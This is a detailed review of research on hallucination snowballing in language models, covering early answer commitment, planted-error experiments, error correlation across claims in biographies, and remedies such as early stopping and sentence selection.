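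Zhang and colleagues support this with a 2023 proof by Merrill and Sabharwal about transformers, the type of neural network these models use. In one step, a transformer can solve only problems that a computer could solve in a fixed number of rounds by working on many parts at once. Tracing a route through a flight network probably isn't such a problem, because the flights you can take next depend on where the last one landed. Unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is wrong, no transformer can answer these route questions in one step for flight networks of every size.

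### Three sets of questions

Zhang and colleagues wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions:

- Is this number prime? All the numbers are primes between 1,000 and 20,000, so the answer is always yes.
- Has a US senator from this state ever attended this university? The researchers removed every pair for which such a senator existed, so the answer is always no.
- Given 12 one-way flights among 14 cities, can you get from one named city to another? The answer is always no.

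Because the answers were fixed, the researchers could easily check the explanations. A model that answers wrongly has to support its answer with a number that isn't a factor, a false claim about a senator, or a route that doesn't work.

The flight questions are easier than the theory might suggest. In the published example, the 14 cities form two separate networks of seven, and the question is whether you can get from B to E. The only flight to E leaves from H, the only flight to H leaves from N, and no flight goes to N, so tracing the route back two steps from E shows that you can't get there from B. All 500 questions use the same pattern with different letters. The proof doesn't rule out solving such a small network in one step, and the researchers acknowledge that it applies only above a certain level of difficulty. The proof also doesn't cover the senator questions.

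The theory also doesn't explain why the models did worse than chance. A model that couldn't work out the answers and guessed evenly would get half of them right. Mean accuracy was 39.87% for ChatGPT and 16.6% for GPT-4, so both must have favoured the wrong answer. For primes, "no" is a sensible guess, because only about 11% of the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 are prime. The models may similarly have tended to guess "yes" when asked whether there was ever a certain kind of senator.

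### Asking again in a new session

After each wrong answer, the researchers asked the same model, in a new session, about the false claims it had used to support that answer. Depending on the question, they asked whether each factor divided the number, whether the senator had represented the state and attended the university, or whether the flights in the route were on the list and connected with each other. They called a claim snowballed only if the model now rejected it.

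| Questions | ChatGPT: wrong answers | ChatGPT: false support rejected | GPT-4: wrong answers | GPT-4: false support rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Primes | 67.8% | 36.9% | 74.8% | 92.5% |
| Senators | 30.6% | 68.6% | 87.0% | 74.3% |
| Flights | 82.0% | 96.6% | 88.4% | 94.3% |
| Average | 60.13% | 67.37% | 83.40% | 87.03% |

The check is meant to separate snowballing from ignorance. GPT-4 wrongly named Willis Smith as a North Carolina senator who had attended Dartmouth College. In the new session it repeated the claim and added a graduation year, so Zhang and colleagues didn't count this case as snowballing.

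Other cases are less clear. GPT-4 named John P. Hale as a New Hampshire senator whose alma mater was the University of Pennsylvania. In the new session, it said his alma mater was Bowdoin College, which counted as rejecting its original answer. But the original answer had also said that he earned a degree from Bowdoin and then attended Pennsylvania's law school, so the two answers don't clearly contradict each other.

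In the 2024 version of the study, Zhang and colleagues added Llama 2 70B, which got 66.67% of the questions wrong and rejected 93.67% of the false claims it had made to support its wrong answers. When they retested the two OpenAI models in March 2024, GPT-4's error rate had fallen to 75.9%, while the rate for GPT-3.5, which they had called ChatGPT, had risen to 88.6%. Both models now rejected more than 90% of their false supporting claims.

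### A possible bias towards "no"

In the new session, the correct reply is "no" for every false factor and invented flight, and for at least one of the two questions about each senator, so a model that always answered "no" would pass the check perfectly. Zhang and colleagues describe no control for this, such as also asking about true factors.

A control would measure how often the model rejects true claims. Subtracting that rate from the rate at which it rejects false claims shows how well it can tell them apart. The study reports only the rate for false claims. GPT-4 rejected 92.5% of its false factorisations. If it would also reject 10% of true ones, the difference would be 82.5 points, which would be good evidence of knowledge, but if it would reject 90% of them, the difference would be only 2.5 points.

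A model that can't do the division may guess when asked whether one number is a factor of another, because "no" is usually the right answer. For example, only one whole number in 13 is divisible by 13.

Some of the results are evidence against a general bias towards answering "no". ChatGPT rejected only 36.9% of its false factorisations, and GPT-4 correctly confirmed that Hale had represented New Hampshire. GPT-4 also answered "yes" to most of the original questions about senators and flights, when the correct answer was "no".

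More worryingly, in the March 2024 results GPT-3.5 called 94.6% of the primes non-prime, up from 67.8%, and rejected 99.4% of its false factorisations, up from 36.9%. Better arithmetic could explain the second change, but a stronger tendency to answer "no" to questions about numbers would explain both.

The flight questions are the most convincing part of the study, because the model can check a flight by looking for it in a list of twelve, without stored knowledge or arithmetic. GPT-4 could probably do this, though a few questions about real flights would still have been a useful control.

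Checking a claim in a new session is also easier than answering the original question. Testing a proposed factor takes one division, whereas finding one can take many. A model might therefore invent a senator and later reject the claim even if it had never committed to an answer. To test this, an experimenter could ask for the names of any senators who fit, without first asking for a yes or no, and count how often the same false names appear.

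### Reasoning first, and other ways of choosing tokens

If committing to an answer early causes the false justifications, a model should make fewer errors when it reasons before it answers. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the questions cut ChatGPT's error rate from 60.13% to 9.40% and GPT-4's from 83.40% to 3.87%. With this prompt, both models answered every question about senators correctly.

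With the new prompt, GPT-4 gave 58 wrong answers, and 55 of them (about 95%) contained snowballed claims, which GPT-4 could itself reject. With the original prompt, it gave 1,251 wrong answers, and 1,086 of them contained such claims. The new prompt therefore reduced the number of snowballed answers by about 95%, but an answer that went wrong was still likely to contain a snowballed claim.

Errors in the reasoning can also lead to further errors. In the third step of one solution, ChatGPT listed three flights from city E, although only two existed. In the fourth step, it chose the invented flight to continue the route. ChatGPT rejected this flight when asked about it separately.

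Llama 2 70B didn't benefit overall. Its error rate stayed at about 67%, and on primes it rose from 49.6% to 73.4%.

The prompt also worked much less well on questions that combined three problems, such as whether any of three numbers is not prime. GPT-4 got 56.87% of these wrong and ChatGPT 60.20%, and the researchers noticed the models again committing to answers too early. The paper's sample question wrongly treats 2171, which is 13 × 167, as prime. If the test questions contain similar mistakes, the researchers marked some correct answers as wrong.

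Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model pick less likely tokens more often, didn't help either. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4's error rate was 82.53% at a temperature of 0.6 and 81.67% at 0.9, almost the same as when it always picked the most likely token. Sampling can help only if the model gives a different first word a reasonably high probability.

Beam search seemed more promising. It keeps several partial answers going and chooses the one with the highest overall probability, so an answer that starts with the right word could be chosen if its explanation is more probable. OpenAI's interface didn't offer this method, so the researchers couldn't test it for the 2023 preprint. For the 2024 version, they ran Llama 2 70B with ten partial answers. It made exactly 1,000 errors in 1,500 questions, the same total as without beam search. The error rate fell from 49.6% to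 35.2% on primes and from 97.4% to 91.8% on flights, but rose from 53.0% to 73.0% on senators. This makes sense if a false explanation can be just as probable as a true one.

### Later tests of the same idea

*HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models, all released before 2025, on the same three kinds of question. The prompts required the models to answer first. GPT-4 answered 86% of the questions wrongly and Llama 3 70B 87%, so the poor performance isn't specific to the models in the original study.

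RedPajama 3B, a much weaker model, got only 39% wrong, but that probably doesn't mean it was better at the task. The correct answer is no in two of the three sets, so if the sets are equally large, a model that always answers no would be wrong only a third of the time. Having some questions in each set whose answer is yes and some whose answer is no would prevent this.

Ravichander and colleagues also searched a collection of web text that developers may have used to train the Llama models. The text often contained the correct university for senators the models had made false claims about. This makes it less likely that the models simply lacked the information, though a model can't always recall what was in its training text. The researchers didn't repeat the check in a new session.

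*Order Matters in Hallucination* (Xie, 2024) changed only whether models gave their answer before or after their reasons. In one example, Claude compared 9.11 with 9.9 correctly when given the plain question, but got it wrong when told to answer first. In a small trial with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the two orders led to contradictory answers on 7 of 30 questions.

Some models that called 9.11 the larger number went on to give sound reasoning. This is inconsistent, but it isn't snowballing, because the models don't invent anything to support their answer. Asking for the reasoning first also gives a model more steps to work out the answer, so better accuracy could come from those extra steps as well as from committing to an answer later.

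No one appears to have fully repeated the snowballing study, including the new-session check, with models from 2025 or 2026. Models that use thinking would probably answer the original questions easily, as GPT-4 did when it worked step by step. A useful repetition would need either harder questions or models with thinking switched off. It would also need to mix true claims in with the false ones.

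### Commitment during thinking

A model that generates reasoning before it answers doesn't have to guess in its first visible word. But it may still settle on an answer early in its reasoning and use the rest of that reasoning to justify it.

In mathematics, models seem to do much of their reasoning before they settle on an answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied eight models on five sets of problems and marked each point in the thinking where a possible final answer appeared. Between 52% and 83% of the tokens came before the first such answer, whereas GPT-4 opened with its answer, "No".

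The models rarely changed an answer once they had given it. More than 90% of the later passages confirmed the previous answer, and for most models fewer than 2% replaced a wrong answer with a right one. Many of the confirmed answers were right, so the change in accuracy is a better measure of how much the extra thinking helped. Final answers were only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than first ones. If 70% of first answers were right, for example, a gain of 3 points would mean that the extra thinking reduced the number of wrong answers by a tenth.

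*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) similarly found that a wrong first step usually leads to a wrong final answer. Neither result proves that the early error caused the later one, because a hard problem can make a model fail at both points.

Answering questions from memory is closer to writing biographies. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 models, including GPT-5, and found that longer thinking didn't consistently reduce false answers. Some models gave more false answers when they thought longer, mainly because they tried to answer questions they had declined with less thinking.

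Some passages in the thinking of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, look like snowballing. The model was asked when a researcher had received an honour, and its thinking first gave the date as "maybe in 2005". It then referred to the researcher's CV and an online list of recipients, neither of which the model could consult, and treated 2005 as fairly certain. The date was wrong. These passages don't show whether the model would have rejected its invented details in a new session, so they don't meet the full definition of snowballing.

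On one set of questions, the wrong final answer first appeared, on average, 45.7% of the way through gpt-oss-20b's thinking at the lowest reasoning setting and 17.2% of the way through at the highest. Zhao, Hooi and Ng describe the answer as appearing earlier, but this is true only relative to the length of the thinking, which was more than eight times as long at the highest setting. By a rough calculation from these averages, the wrong answer appeared later at the highest setting, after about three times as many tokens, and about twelve times as much text followed it.

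Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, examined long reasoning about internet technical standards. Some of their questions contained about three false statements each. Even in cases that ended in a false answer, the reasoning corrected or rejected about 74% of these statements, but it also introduced about five false claims of its own per case. Sometimes it identified a statement in the question as false and then invented support for it anyway. This resembles snowballing, except that the user made the original error.

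When Lu and colleagues edited the reasoning where the error began, they reversed the false outcome in only 22.5% of cases. If the early false claim were the only cause of what followed, correcting it should have helped much more often. The model may have been likely to make the same mistake even without the claim in the text.

### Answers that a model favours before it starts reasoning

A model may lean towards an answer before it writes any reasoning. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) studied five small models that were not specially trained to reason. They trained simple classifiers to predict a model's final yes or no from its internal activity just before it began reasoning. Guessing would score 50%.

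The classifiers scored at least 98% on questions about anachronisms and social behaviour, but only 69% to 88% on logical deduction. Step-by-step reasoning also helped most on logical deduction, where it raised the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B, for example, from 65.4% to 89.6%. Early commitment therefore seems to depend on the task. A model that needs the written steps to work out an answer is less able to commit to one beforehand.

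Cox and colleagues then altered the models' internal activity to push them towards the wrong answer. One model had to judge whether a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi shooting a free throw was plausible. When pushed, it wrote that Messi was a basketball player and called the sentence plausible. In other cases the stated facts were true but the conclusion didn't follow from them. The researchers kept up the push while the model wrote its final answer, so they can't tell how much of the effect came from an earlier commitment.

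They had little success in changing the answers of the one thinking model they tested. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) had more success with Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B in *Therefore I am. I Think*. These models had to decide whether to use an external tool, such as a function provided by a program. Classifiers could predict the decision before the models' first word of thinking, with a score above 90%.

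At the strongest setting, pushing the models towards the opposite decision changed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the test. A push in an unrelated direction changed none. In one case, a user asked for a song, but the only available tool controlled the volume. Qwen3-4B's original response was that it couldn't play music. When pushed, it produced reasoning that led to setting the volume to 100.

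Thinking didn't protect Qwen3-4B from this. In one test, the push towards using a tool changed 62% of its decisions with thinking and 29% without. But the researchers applied the push at every token, so longer thinking also gave the push more chances to affect the decision.

A high classifier score doesn't prove that the model has already committed to a decision. If the request plainly matches an available tool, a classifier could predict the decision from that match alone. In at least some cases the decision wasn't yet fixed, because the classifier's prediction before the model's thinking differed from its prediction at the end up to a fifth of the time.

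## Whether one error makes the next more likely

A model that has wrongly called a prime number composite may go on to invent a factor, because a false answer has no true justification. An early error could also make mistakes about other things more likely. Researchers have looked for this effect by planting errors in the text a model continues and by tracking errors that models make on their own.

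### Planted errors in a running sum

Sinha and colleagues used a task that needs no knowledge beyond the prompt. The prompt contained a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn the user named a word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to the running total and reply with the new total. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. By turn 15, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

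To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with totals of their own, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so a long history causes some loss of accuracy by itself. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong totals rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning, a model's tendency to make more errors when the text it continues contains its own earlier errors.

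Larger models handled the long history better than smaller ones, but they didn't handle the errors in it any better. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 if every earlier total was right, but became less accurate as the researchers added wrong totals.

Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model changed the previous total by the right amount, even if the total itself was wrong. For example, a model that starts from a total that is 10 too high and adds the next number correctly gets credit for that turn. The drop in accuracy therefore reflects new mistakes, not one old mistake carried forward.

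Carrying a mistake forward is a separate effect, and it can be very strong. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process records one at a time and number each of them. The model made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised one number by ten, about 100 steps into each run. In all 20 runs the later numbers stayed ten too high, although the model still added one correctly each time. When each message began with a reminder of the true count, the model returned to it within two steps, again in all 20 runs. The equivalent error in a biography is a wrong birth year that makes every later age wrong.

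### From arithmetic to factual writing

The running sum is only indirect evidence about factual writing. Every turn repeats the same small task, so a history full of wrong totals works like a set of examples of doing it wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest a link with in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. A biography contains much less repetition, so a wrong birth year isn't an example of how to name somebody's employer.

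The experiment also used far more errors than a good model makes in a biography. Fewer than one in ten of the claims in GPT-4o's biographies were false, whereas some of the planted histories were wrong throughout. And the task gave models all the information they needed, while a model writing from memory can make an error because it never learned the fact.

Sinha and colleagues looked for the same effect in more realistic tasks by reading records of AI agents' failed runs. They judged that something like self-conditioning was present in about 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (a simulated shop), and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world). An agent might, for example, keep rewording a search that had already failed. But they looked only at failures and had to judge from the records which steps were mistakes, and an agent that can't find a product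 will also repeat itself if the task is too hard for it.

### Asking again about the planted error

Other researchers have planted an error and then asked a question about the same subject. Zhong, Feng and colleagues (2024) did this with images in *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models*. For each image, they used ChatGPT to write a description containing a specific falsehood, and put it into a conversation as the model's own earlier reply. They then asked a question that the model would get wrong if it relied on the falsehood. Using 4,973 examples, they compared the model's accuracy with its accuracy on the same questions without the earlier conversation.

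| Earlier conversation | Accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 7B |
| --- | --- |
| None | 71.2% |
| An unrelated question and answer | 65.4% |
| A true description of the image | 89.3% |
| A false description of the image | 15.0% |

The middle two rows are needed because extra text can cause errors by itself. In Serval's experiment, inserting irrelevant text before each step made the numbering go wrong in all 20 runs, even though no error had been planted. For LLaVA, an unrelated exchange lowered accuracy by about 6 points, and a false description lowered it by 56. A true description of similar length raised accuracy. The model seems to have taken its answers from the description, whether or not the description matched the image.

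When the question asked for a word or short phrase, all the open models lost at least 31 points, while GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, lost about 8. Without that instruction, GPT-4V lost about 10. It sometimes corrected the false description before answering. Zhong and colleagues also ran a smaller trial with the models' own errors. They took questions that a model could answer correctly when asked alone, and asked them again after the model's mistaken description. More than 59% of the new answers repeated the mistake.

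Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, put a wrong answer in the assistant's earlier turn and then posed the same problem again. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did 38% worse in mathematics and 40% worse in coding. In tests with smaller models, repeating the mistake five times instead of once reduced performance by at least another 14%. Models also stuck to an earlier solution when it was correct and other good solutions existed. They therefore seem to copy from the context whether or not it is correct, which does harm when it is wrong.

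In *Shadows in the Attention*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that models made more errors when questions included more misleading snippets. However, GPT-4o wrote the snippets, and most error rates were already above 80% after the first snippet.

These experiments show that a model often repeats a false statement when someone asks about the same thing again. What matters most for a long answer is whether a false statement about one thing, such as a man's coat, makes the model more likely to be wrong about another, such as the car behind him, and these experiments don't measure that. In the one experiment that tested this with biographies, Zhao and colleagues falsified a detail in the first sentence, and the rest of the text was about as accurate as before.

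### Does thinking remove the effect?

In the running-sum task, Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were equally accurate at turn 100 no matter how many of the earlier totals in their history were wrong, even if all of them were. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to complete a task instead of continuing a pattern. The models also start each turn without the thinking from previous turns, and the researchers noticed that the models' new thinking didn't refer to the earlier totals.

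Models without thinking still became less accurate when the history contained more errors, even when prompted to reason step by step. Keeping only the last few turns of the history did help them. This task allows that because the next total depends only on the latest one, but cutting turns also shortens the input, so the improvement may not come entirely from removing errors.

Thinking protects models less from an error when they have to examine it. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem, told them to check these drafts, and asked for a new solution. One task was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24. On 653 fairly hard puzzles, Qwen3-32B succeeded 78% of the time without a draft, 43% with one wrong draft and 25% with two. Its new attempts were also closer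 in structure to the wrong draft than its attempts from scratch were.

Telling the models that the draft was wrong didn't restore their accuracy on most tasks. The strongest models were much less affected. On math competition problems, GPT-5 lost at most about 6 points and Gemini 3 Pro about 4, though each competition supplied only 10 to 21 problems.

The two results probably differ because the tasks did. In the running sum, a thinking model could ignore its earlier answers. Cheng and colleagues told the models to check each draft before writing a new solution, so the models had to work through the mistakes first. Asking a chatbot to continue or revise a long report is more like the second task. When a model writes a biography in one go, its thinking comes before the visible answer, so it doesn't think afresh before each sentence.

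### Chains of false claims in ordinary answers

Chakrabarti studied errors that models made on their own, not planted ones. Eleven open models from three families, all with thinking switched off, wrote about 64 people from Min and colleagues' study, 48 topics from WildHallucinations and 401 topics from LongFact++, an extended version of the LongFact prompts. Claude labelled the claims, using web search for the people and the LongFact++ topics.

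For four Qwen3 models, Chakrabarti compared how often false claims followed true ones with how often they followed other false ones. The ratio of the two is the relative risk. The table also gives the odds ratio, which makes the same comparison using odds (the chance that a claim is false divided by the chance that it is true). The figures exclude answers that were entirely true or entirely false.

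| Model | False after a true claim | False after a false claim | Difference in points | Relative risk | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74% | 80% | 6 | 1.08 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48% | 68% | 20 | 1.40 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 39% | 60% | 21 | 1.54 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29% | 50% | 21 | 1.71 | 2.4 |

Chakrabarti concludes from the relative risks that errors compound faster in bigger models, but much of the growth in relative risk comes from the larger models making fewer errors after true claims. The fewer of these errors a model makes, the higher its relative risk can be. If 74% of the claims that follow a true claim are false, the relative risk can't exceed 1/0.74, or 1.35, even if every false claim is followed by another. For the 8B model, the limit is about 3.4.

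The odds ratio has no such ceiling, and it also rises with model size, so the link between errors is stronger in the larger models than in the smallest one. Nearly all of that increase comes between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and from there to 8 billion the odds ratio and the difference in points hardly change. In a smaller test with 32 prompts, where the models always chose their most likely next token, the relative risk peaked at 2.14 for the 4B model and was 1.79 for the 14B one.

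The table also shows that larger models are less likely to follow one false claim with another. After an error, the 0.6B model made another error 80% of the time, and the 8B model did so 50% of the time.

Differences between topics explain some of the link. The relative risk for Qwen3-8B was 2.85 when Chakrabarti included the answers that were entirely true or entirely false, and 1.71 without them. A finer control might reduce it further. The earlier example with familiar and obscure subjects produced the 8B model's figures without any effect of one claim on the next. Chakrabarti generated 25 answers to each prompt with the same model, which makes it possible to check whether, among answers on one topic, those with an early error contain more errors later. This comparison would hold the topic constant, though the answers could still differ in which facts they cover.

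### Are bigger models less reliable?

Chakrabarti makes a broader claim, that bigger language models are less reliable. It rests on how much the error rate rises from the start of an answer to its end, as a percentage of the starting rate. Adding that rise to the starting rate gives the error rate at the end. These are the figures for Qwen3 on LongFact++:

| Model | Error rate at the start | Relative rise | Error rate at the end | Rise in points |
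| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6B | 63.0% | 13.9% | 71.8% | 8.8 |
| 1.7B | 38.3% | 48.5% | 56.9% | 18.6 |
| 4B | 26.5% | 86.6% | 49.4% | 22.9 |
| 8B | 21.2% | 96.6% | 41.7% | 20.5 |
| 14B | 18.7% | 82.1% | 34.1% | 15.4 |
| 32B | 11.1% | 152.8% | 28.1% | 17.0 |

The largest model has by far the biggest relative rise in error rate, but it is still the most accurate at the end. Its last claims are more reliable than the 1.7B model's first ones. The largest is therefore the best choice among these models for a long answer.

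The 100% ceiling on error rates distorts this comparison too. Chakrabarti reports that the relative rise in error rate grows up to 39-fold with model size. That figure comes from comparing Qwen3-1.7B with Qwen3-32B on biographies, where their error rates rise by 5.8% and 229.6%. The smaller model starts with 90.1% of its claims false, so its error rate couldn't have risen by more than 11% in relative terms.

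On the other two collections, the error rate at the end of an answer doesn't fall steadily with model size. About 45% of the claims at the end of Qwen3-32B's biographies are false, compared with 36% for the 14B model. On WildHallucinations the figures are 85% and 70%. These estimates are rough because they cover only 64 people and 48 topics. But in all three families and on all three collections, the largest model ends with a lower error rate than the smallest.

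Chakrabarti found that on LongFact++, the odds that a claim is false roughly triple over the course of an answer by the 32B model but rise by only half in one by the 0.6B model. Earlier errors causing later ones could explain this difference. So could facts exhaustion, if extra size mainly improves a model's recall of well-known facts. A larger model would then start with claims that are nearly all true, and its odds of error would rise more when it reached obscure facts. The smallest model gets most of the well-known facts wrong too, so its odds would rise less.

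### Changing the model's words as it writes

To show that errors cause errors, Chakrabarti intervened while the models were writing, with the help of a larger model from the same family. For each candidate token x, let p(x) be the probability that the smaller model gives it and s(x) the probability from the stronger one. Their disagreement is

δ(x) = ln p(x) − ln s(x)

A large positive value means that the smaller model finds the token much more likely than the stronger one does. If μ is the average of δ, weighted by p, then

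average of δ² = μ² + variance of δ

Chakrabarti calls the variance "risk". At the first false claim in an answer, both the risk and the smaller model's uncertainty jump. The uncertainty falls halfway back within one token, while the risk takes three to five tokens to do the same. On this account, the model is still likely to go wrong after its uncertainty has partly subsided.

The timing is a problem for this explanation. In the intervention experiment, the Qwen3 models' answers contained about eight claims in 256 tokens, or roughly one every 30 tokens. After 30 tokens, the jump in risk has halved at least six times. Risk does level off slightly above its original value, at 0.82 instead of 0.75 for Qwen3-8B (expressed as a standard deviation), and that small difference would have to account for most of the effect. The jump itself could matter only for claims that follow each other closely,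 often in the same sentence.

The intervention reduced the variance and left μ unchanged, by replacing the smaller model's probabilities with

q(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(−λ(δ(x) − μ)² + νδ(x))

Here λ sets the strength, and ν keeps the average at μ. Each time the smaller model gave an unusually low probability to the stronger model's most likely token, the system changed the choice of two tokens.

In six models, the best setting for each reduced the share of false claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74%. For Qwen3-8B, the share fell from 34.6% to 12.8%. Chakrabarti chose each setting from up to twelve after seeing the results, and used only about 20 answers for each Qwen3 and OLMo model, so the true effects are probably smaller. Chakrabarti describes the reported reductions as an upper limit. But when the change started at the trigger, the method reduced errors in all six models at both strengths,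 so the whole effect is unlikely to be luck.

### Whose knowledge prevented the errors?

The stronger model may have supplied facts that the smaller one lacked. Chakrabarti held μ fixed to prevent this. For example, suppose the smaller model gives four possible birthplaces probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the stronger model gives them 60%, 25%, 14.9% and 0.1%. Halving the variance changes the smaller model's probabilities to about 9%, 45%, 41% and 5%.

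The method makes the stronger model's top choice much less likely, so it doesn't supply that model's answer. But it also halves the probability of the place that the stronger model almost rules out, which the smaller model couldn't have identified as one to avoid. The method intervenes where the stronger model is confident and the smaller one isn't, so the stronger model influences both when changes happen and which words are chosen.

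Increasing the variance at the same moments didn't help the Qwen3 and OLMo models, which makes it unlikely that just any disturbance would reduce errors. We would expect this result if the stronger model's probabilities carry useful information. A better control would keep the timing but shuffle the values of δ among the candidate tokens.

The example also doesn't explain why the claims became more accurate when the method makes the stronger model's first choice less likely. Perhaps the second choices were often vaguer. "Born in Norway" is more likely to be true than "born in Tromsø", and each counts as one claim. The number of claims changed by less than 10%, but Chakrabarti didn't measure how specific they were.

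A more basic problem is that the intervention changes how the model picks later words but leaves earlier errors in the text. Better word choices should prevent later errors whether or not earlier ones make them more likely. To test for propagation, an experimenter would correct the first false claim, let the model continue as usual, and compare the result with the uncorrected version.

Chakrabarti's second test addresses the question more directly because it changes only the words between two consecutive false claims. With those words changed, the second error disappeared in 21% to 60% of cases, depending on the model and setting. But Chakrabarti selected cases in which the second claim was false, so the error rate without the change was 100% by design. Generating the continuation again would make some of those claims true by chance, even without the change.

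The table of consecutive claims gives a rough idea of how many second errors plain rewriting would avoid. Qwen3-8B follows a false claim with a true one half of the time, so rewriting might avoid about 50% of the second errors, while the intervention avoided 33% to 39%. For Qwen3-4B, rewriting might avoid 40%, and the intervention avoided 50% to 52%. For Qwen3-1.7B, rewriting might avoid 32%, and the intervention avoided 21% to 28%. Rewriting might do worse than these estimates, because topics that produce two false claims in a row are probably harder than average. Even so, the intervention's success is evidence about risk only if it beats plain rewriting, and these numbers don't show that it does.

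### A weak correlation and a high relative risk

Two studies found links of about the same strength between one error and the next, but described them differently. Zhao and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.1 between neighbouring claims in biographies written by GPT-4o and called error propagation weak. Chakrabarti found a relative risk of up to 1.71 and called it snowballing.

If m is the overall error rate and r the correlation between neighbouring claims, then

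P(false after a false claim) = m + r(1 − m)

P(false after a true claim) = m(1 − r)

A small correlation can go with a large relative risk when errors are rare. About 9% of GPT-4o's claims were false. With a correlation of r = 0.1, a claim is false 18.1% of the time after a false one and 8.1% of the time after a true one. The relative risk is about 2.2, higher than for any of the Qwen3 models in the table. The odds ratio is 2.5, almost the same as the 2.4 for Qwen3-8B, although that model's correlation is twice as large, at 0.21.

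If the whole correlation were causal, so that each false claim made the next more likely to be false, the link would account for about one in ten of GPT-4o's errors and one in five of Qwen3-8B's. Without it, GPT-4o's error rate would be 8.1% instead of 9%. The effect of such a link also levels off within a few claims, as in the two-state chain, so it can't explain an error rate that keeps rising throughout a long answer.

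Some of the correlation may come from neighbouring claims that share one mistake, like the two about Velin's medal. If one false claim in ten is followed by a second that comes from the same mistake, that would give a correlation of 0.1 even if separate mistakes were independent. To explain Qwen3-8B's correlation this way, the share would have to be one in five. Such pairs are common enough in the examples from Min and colleagues' data to make this plausible, and it would fit Zhao and colleagues' finding that the correlation nearly vanishes beyond the next claim. Chakrabarti recorded where each claim begins and ends, so it would be easy to drop pairs from the same sentence and see how much of the correlation remains.

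The experiments with planted errors are compatible with one error making another more likely only over a short stretch of text. Models repeat an error when a later question concerns the same thing, and they make new errors when the task repeats. In a biography, the claims that depend on an error tend to come right after it, before the text moves on. A stronger test than Zhao and colleagues' would plant a wrong profession or nationality, then separately score the later claims that depend on it and those that don't.

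## Attempts to reduce late errors, and what they show about the causes

In experiments with planted errors, researchers add a mistake and look for further errors later in the text. Remedies instead remove early errors or supply facts that the model lacks, so a change in the later claims may show what had been causing the errors there. But most researchers designed these methods to raise scores rather than to test a cause. Many of the methods also shorten answers, so the model may gain precision but make fewer true claims.

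### Stopping early

If true claims tend to come first, cutting an answer short should raise its precision. Spataru and colleagues tried this with biographies written by LLaMA2-70B. To find an upper limit, they cut each biography at its drift point. This isn't possible in practice, because finding that point requires knowing which claims are true.

They also tested a practical rule that uses consistency to decide where to cut the text. The model writes three more biographies of the same person, and a program measures how closely each sentence of the original matches the most similar sentence in each new one. Facts that the model has learned well should turn up again, while invented ones should vary. The program cuts the text before the first sentence that is over 50% less consistent than the opening one.

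The table includes this rule and some other methods. The values in the last two columns are approximate because each is the average number of claims multiplied by precision.

| Method | Claims | Precision | Supported | Unsupported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full biography | 43.9 | 44.56% | 19.6 | 24.3 |
| Cut at the true drift point | 10.0 | 81.68% | 8.2 | 1.8 |
| Stop once ending the text is among the five likeliest next tokens | 14.5 | 57.96% | 8.4 | 6.1 |
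| Consistency rule | 13.4 | 67.63% | 9.1 | 4.3 |
| Most consistent of five sentences | 40.2 | 53.27% | 21.4 | 18.8 |
| Most consistent of five, with the consistency rule | 17.1 | 67.18% | 11.5 | 5.6 |

The consistency rule keeps about 46% of the supported claims, and cutting at the drift point keeps 42%. About two thirds of the claims that the consistency rule keeps are true, compared with a third of those it removes, so a reader loses about one true claim for every two false ones avoided. That may be worthwhile for medical advice, but not for a first draft that somebody will check.

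Stopping early raises precision whenever later claims are less accurate, for any reason. It removes the obscure facts along with any effects of earlier errors, so its success is consistent with both facts exhaustion and error propagation. The figure of 81.68% is inflated, because Spataru and colleagues used the labels to choose each cut, which would raise precision even in texts with randomly ordered claims.

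A useful control would be to cut every biography after 13 claims, without checking consistency. The rule that stops when an ending is likely comes closest. It is about 10 points less precise than the consistency rule at a similar length, but needs about a tenth of the computation.

The benefit is less clear outside biographies. Spataru and colleagues had the model write 5,000 Wikipedia-style articles and compared them with the real ones. Stopping the text when an ending was likely lowered one measure of factual overlap from 19.45 to 12.72, but raised another, based on questions and answers, from 30.91 to 36.60.

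### Choosing better sentences

A model can write several versions of its next sentence and continue from the best one instead of stopping. Spataru and colleagues had LLaMA2-70B write five versions of each sentence and kept the one most consistent with the extra biographies, excluding repeats. The resulting biographies were almost as long as before but had about two more supported claims and five or six fewer unsupported ones, so the improvement came from better claims.

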